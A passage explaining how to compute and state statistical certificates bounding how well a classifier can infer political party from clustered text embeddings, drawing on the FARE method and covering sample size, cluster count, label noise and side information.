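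The first set contains 5,000 speeches from each party. The Clopper–Pearson interval puts each party's true share at no less than 48.6 percent, so 1/2a and 1/2b are both at most 1.029. The second set gives the party counts in each cluster:

| Cluster | Party A | Party B | Larger party's share | Upper limit on that share | Limit × 1.029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 1,500 | 1,000 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.643 |
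| Roads | 1,300 | 1,200 | 52% | 54.6% | 0.562 |
| Housing | 1,200 | 1,300 | 52% | 54.6% | 0.562 |
| Policing | 1,000 | 1,500 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.643 |

In the third set, each cluster contains a quarter of the speeches. The average of the last column is 0.602, and Hoeffding's inequality adds a little over 0.001. With 95 percent confidence, the best attacker has a balanced accuracy of at most 60.4 percent, and no later classifier has a parity gap above 0.21. The distance measured in the second set is only 0.12, so much of the 0.21 bound allows for sampling error.

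A simpler calculation gives a tighter bound here. Any yes-or-no classifier says yes to some set of clusters. Four clusters have 16 such sets, including the empty set and the set of all four, which produce no gap. For each of the other 14, with 15,000 speeches per party, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true difference between the parties exceeds the measured one by t or more to

e^(−15,000 t²)

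Setting 14 times this probability equal to 0.05 gives t = 0.019. If the whole sample has the same party shares as the table, the certified gap is 0.14 instead of 0.21. FARE's bound is looser partly because it divides the data into three sets and allows for the worst case in every cluster at once.

Both calculations require independent speeches. With one speech from each of 500 authors, 250 per party, the allowance in the simpler calculation would be 0.15 before adding the measured distance. Collecting a hundred speeches from each author would not increase the number of independent authors. Copied text causes the same problem. Jovanović and colleagues duplicated a dataset up to 32 times to see how more data would tighten the bound, and they warn that the results are not valid for the original data. A collection with many reposted press releases could accidentally make the bound misleadingly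 tight in the same way.

### More clusters

With only four clusters, the recipient gets very little information. In a collection of a million speeches, about 250,000 would share each vector, and a search engine could not rank them by relevance. Dividing each cluster into ten would reduce that number to about 25,000. But if every small cluster had the same party shares as the large one it came from, FARE's bound would rise from 0.21 to 0.36, although the parties would be no easier to tell apart. The bound would rise because each interval would be based on 250 speeches instead of 2,500, and there would be ten times as many intervals that could fail.

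Jovanović and colleagues measured this trade-off on census data from California, where the task was to predict income and the protected attribute was sex. These are their results for a setting that favoured accuracy:

| Maximum number of cells | Accuracy on income | Measured parity gap | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 81.0% | 0.062 | 0.229 |
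| 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

Using 50 cells instead of 3 raised accuracy by less than 3 points but more than doubled the bound. The income classifier's own gap fell, but the bound also covers every other classifier.

Searching or comparing texts requires far more distinctions than predicting income, which needs only a few. With 10,000 clusters and 15,000 speeches per party, the allowance in the simpler calculation would be 0.68. Reducing it to 0.05 would require about 2.8 million independent speeches from each party. This kind of certificate is therefore realistic for sorting texts into a few categories, but not for general-purpose embeddings.

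How the clusters are formed also matters. Jovanović and colleagues tried ordinary k-means clustering, which groups similar examples without regard to the protected attribute. They could still compute certificates, but the measured gaps and the bounds were both much worse than with the decision trees. A company with political text would need clusters that mix the parties well, and would lose some information about topic and stance as a result.

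### What a certificate has to name

A bound of 0.21 means little without the conditions under which it holds. For the four clusters, a complete certificate would contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Encoder | This version, with these four clusters |
| Attribute | Party A or party B |
| Source of labels | Party printed on the ballot |
| Population | One speech from each candidate for local office in this year's elections |
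| Attacker class | Every classifier that uses only the cluster |
| Side information | None |
| Confidence | 95 percent, for one encoder chosen before the test |
| Bound | Parity gap of at most 0.21, balanced accuracy of at most 60.4 percent |

The confidence level depends on how many encoders the company tested. If it tests 20 encoders at 95 percent confidence each and publishes the lowest bound, the guaranteed limit on the chance of an error is 20 times 5 percent, or 100 percent. To keep 95 percent confidence for whichever encoder it chooses, it would have to limit the chance of an error to 0.25 percent for each one.

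A certificate for this year's speeches doesn't apply to speeches from a later election in which the parties have changed their themes. When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on California data from 2015 and tested it on data from 2016, its results got somewhat worse. The company would have to draw a new sample and repeat the calculation. This is quick, since training FARE's encoder on the California data took three seconds.

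Wrong labels can make a bound too low. If labels were assigned at random, even vectors that reveal everyone's party would pass. Suppose instead that 10 percent of the party labels in the example are wrong, equally often for both parties and regardless of what the speech is about. Each labelled group is then 90 percent one party and 10 percent the other, so the distance between the labelled groups is only 80 percent of the true distance. A bound of 0.21 for the labels would mean a bound of 0.26 for the actual parties. This correction doesn't work if the errors depend on the text, as they may when someone infers race from dialect.

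The guarantee also fails if recipients have anything besides the cluster. Someone with the original speech can train a classifier on the words and ignore the cluster. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli note that buyers of data may use names, email addresses or social security numbers to link it to other records. Even a less specific fact, such as the candidate's district or stance, can reveal the party when combined with the cluster.

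The bound applies to one speech per person. For ten speeches by the same candidate, it rises from 0.21 to about 0.9 if the speeches are independent given the candidate's party. A bound of 0.9 allows a balanced accuracy of up to 95 percent.
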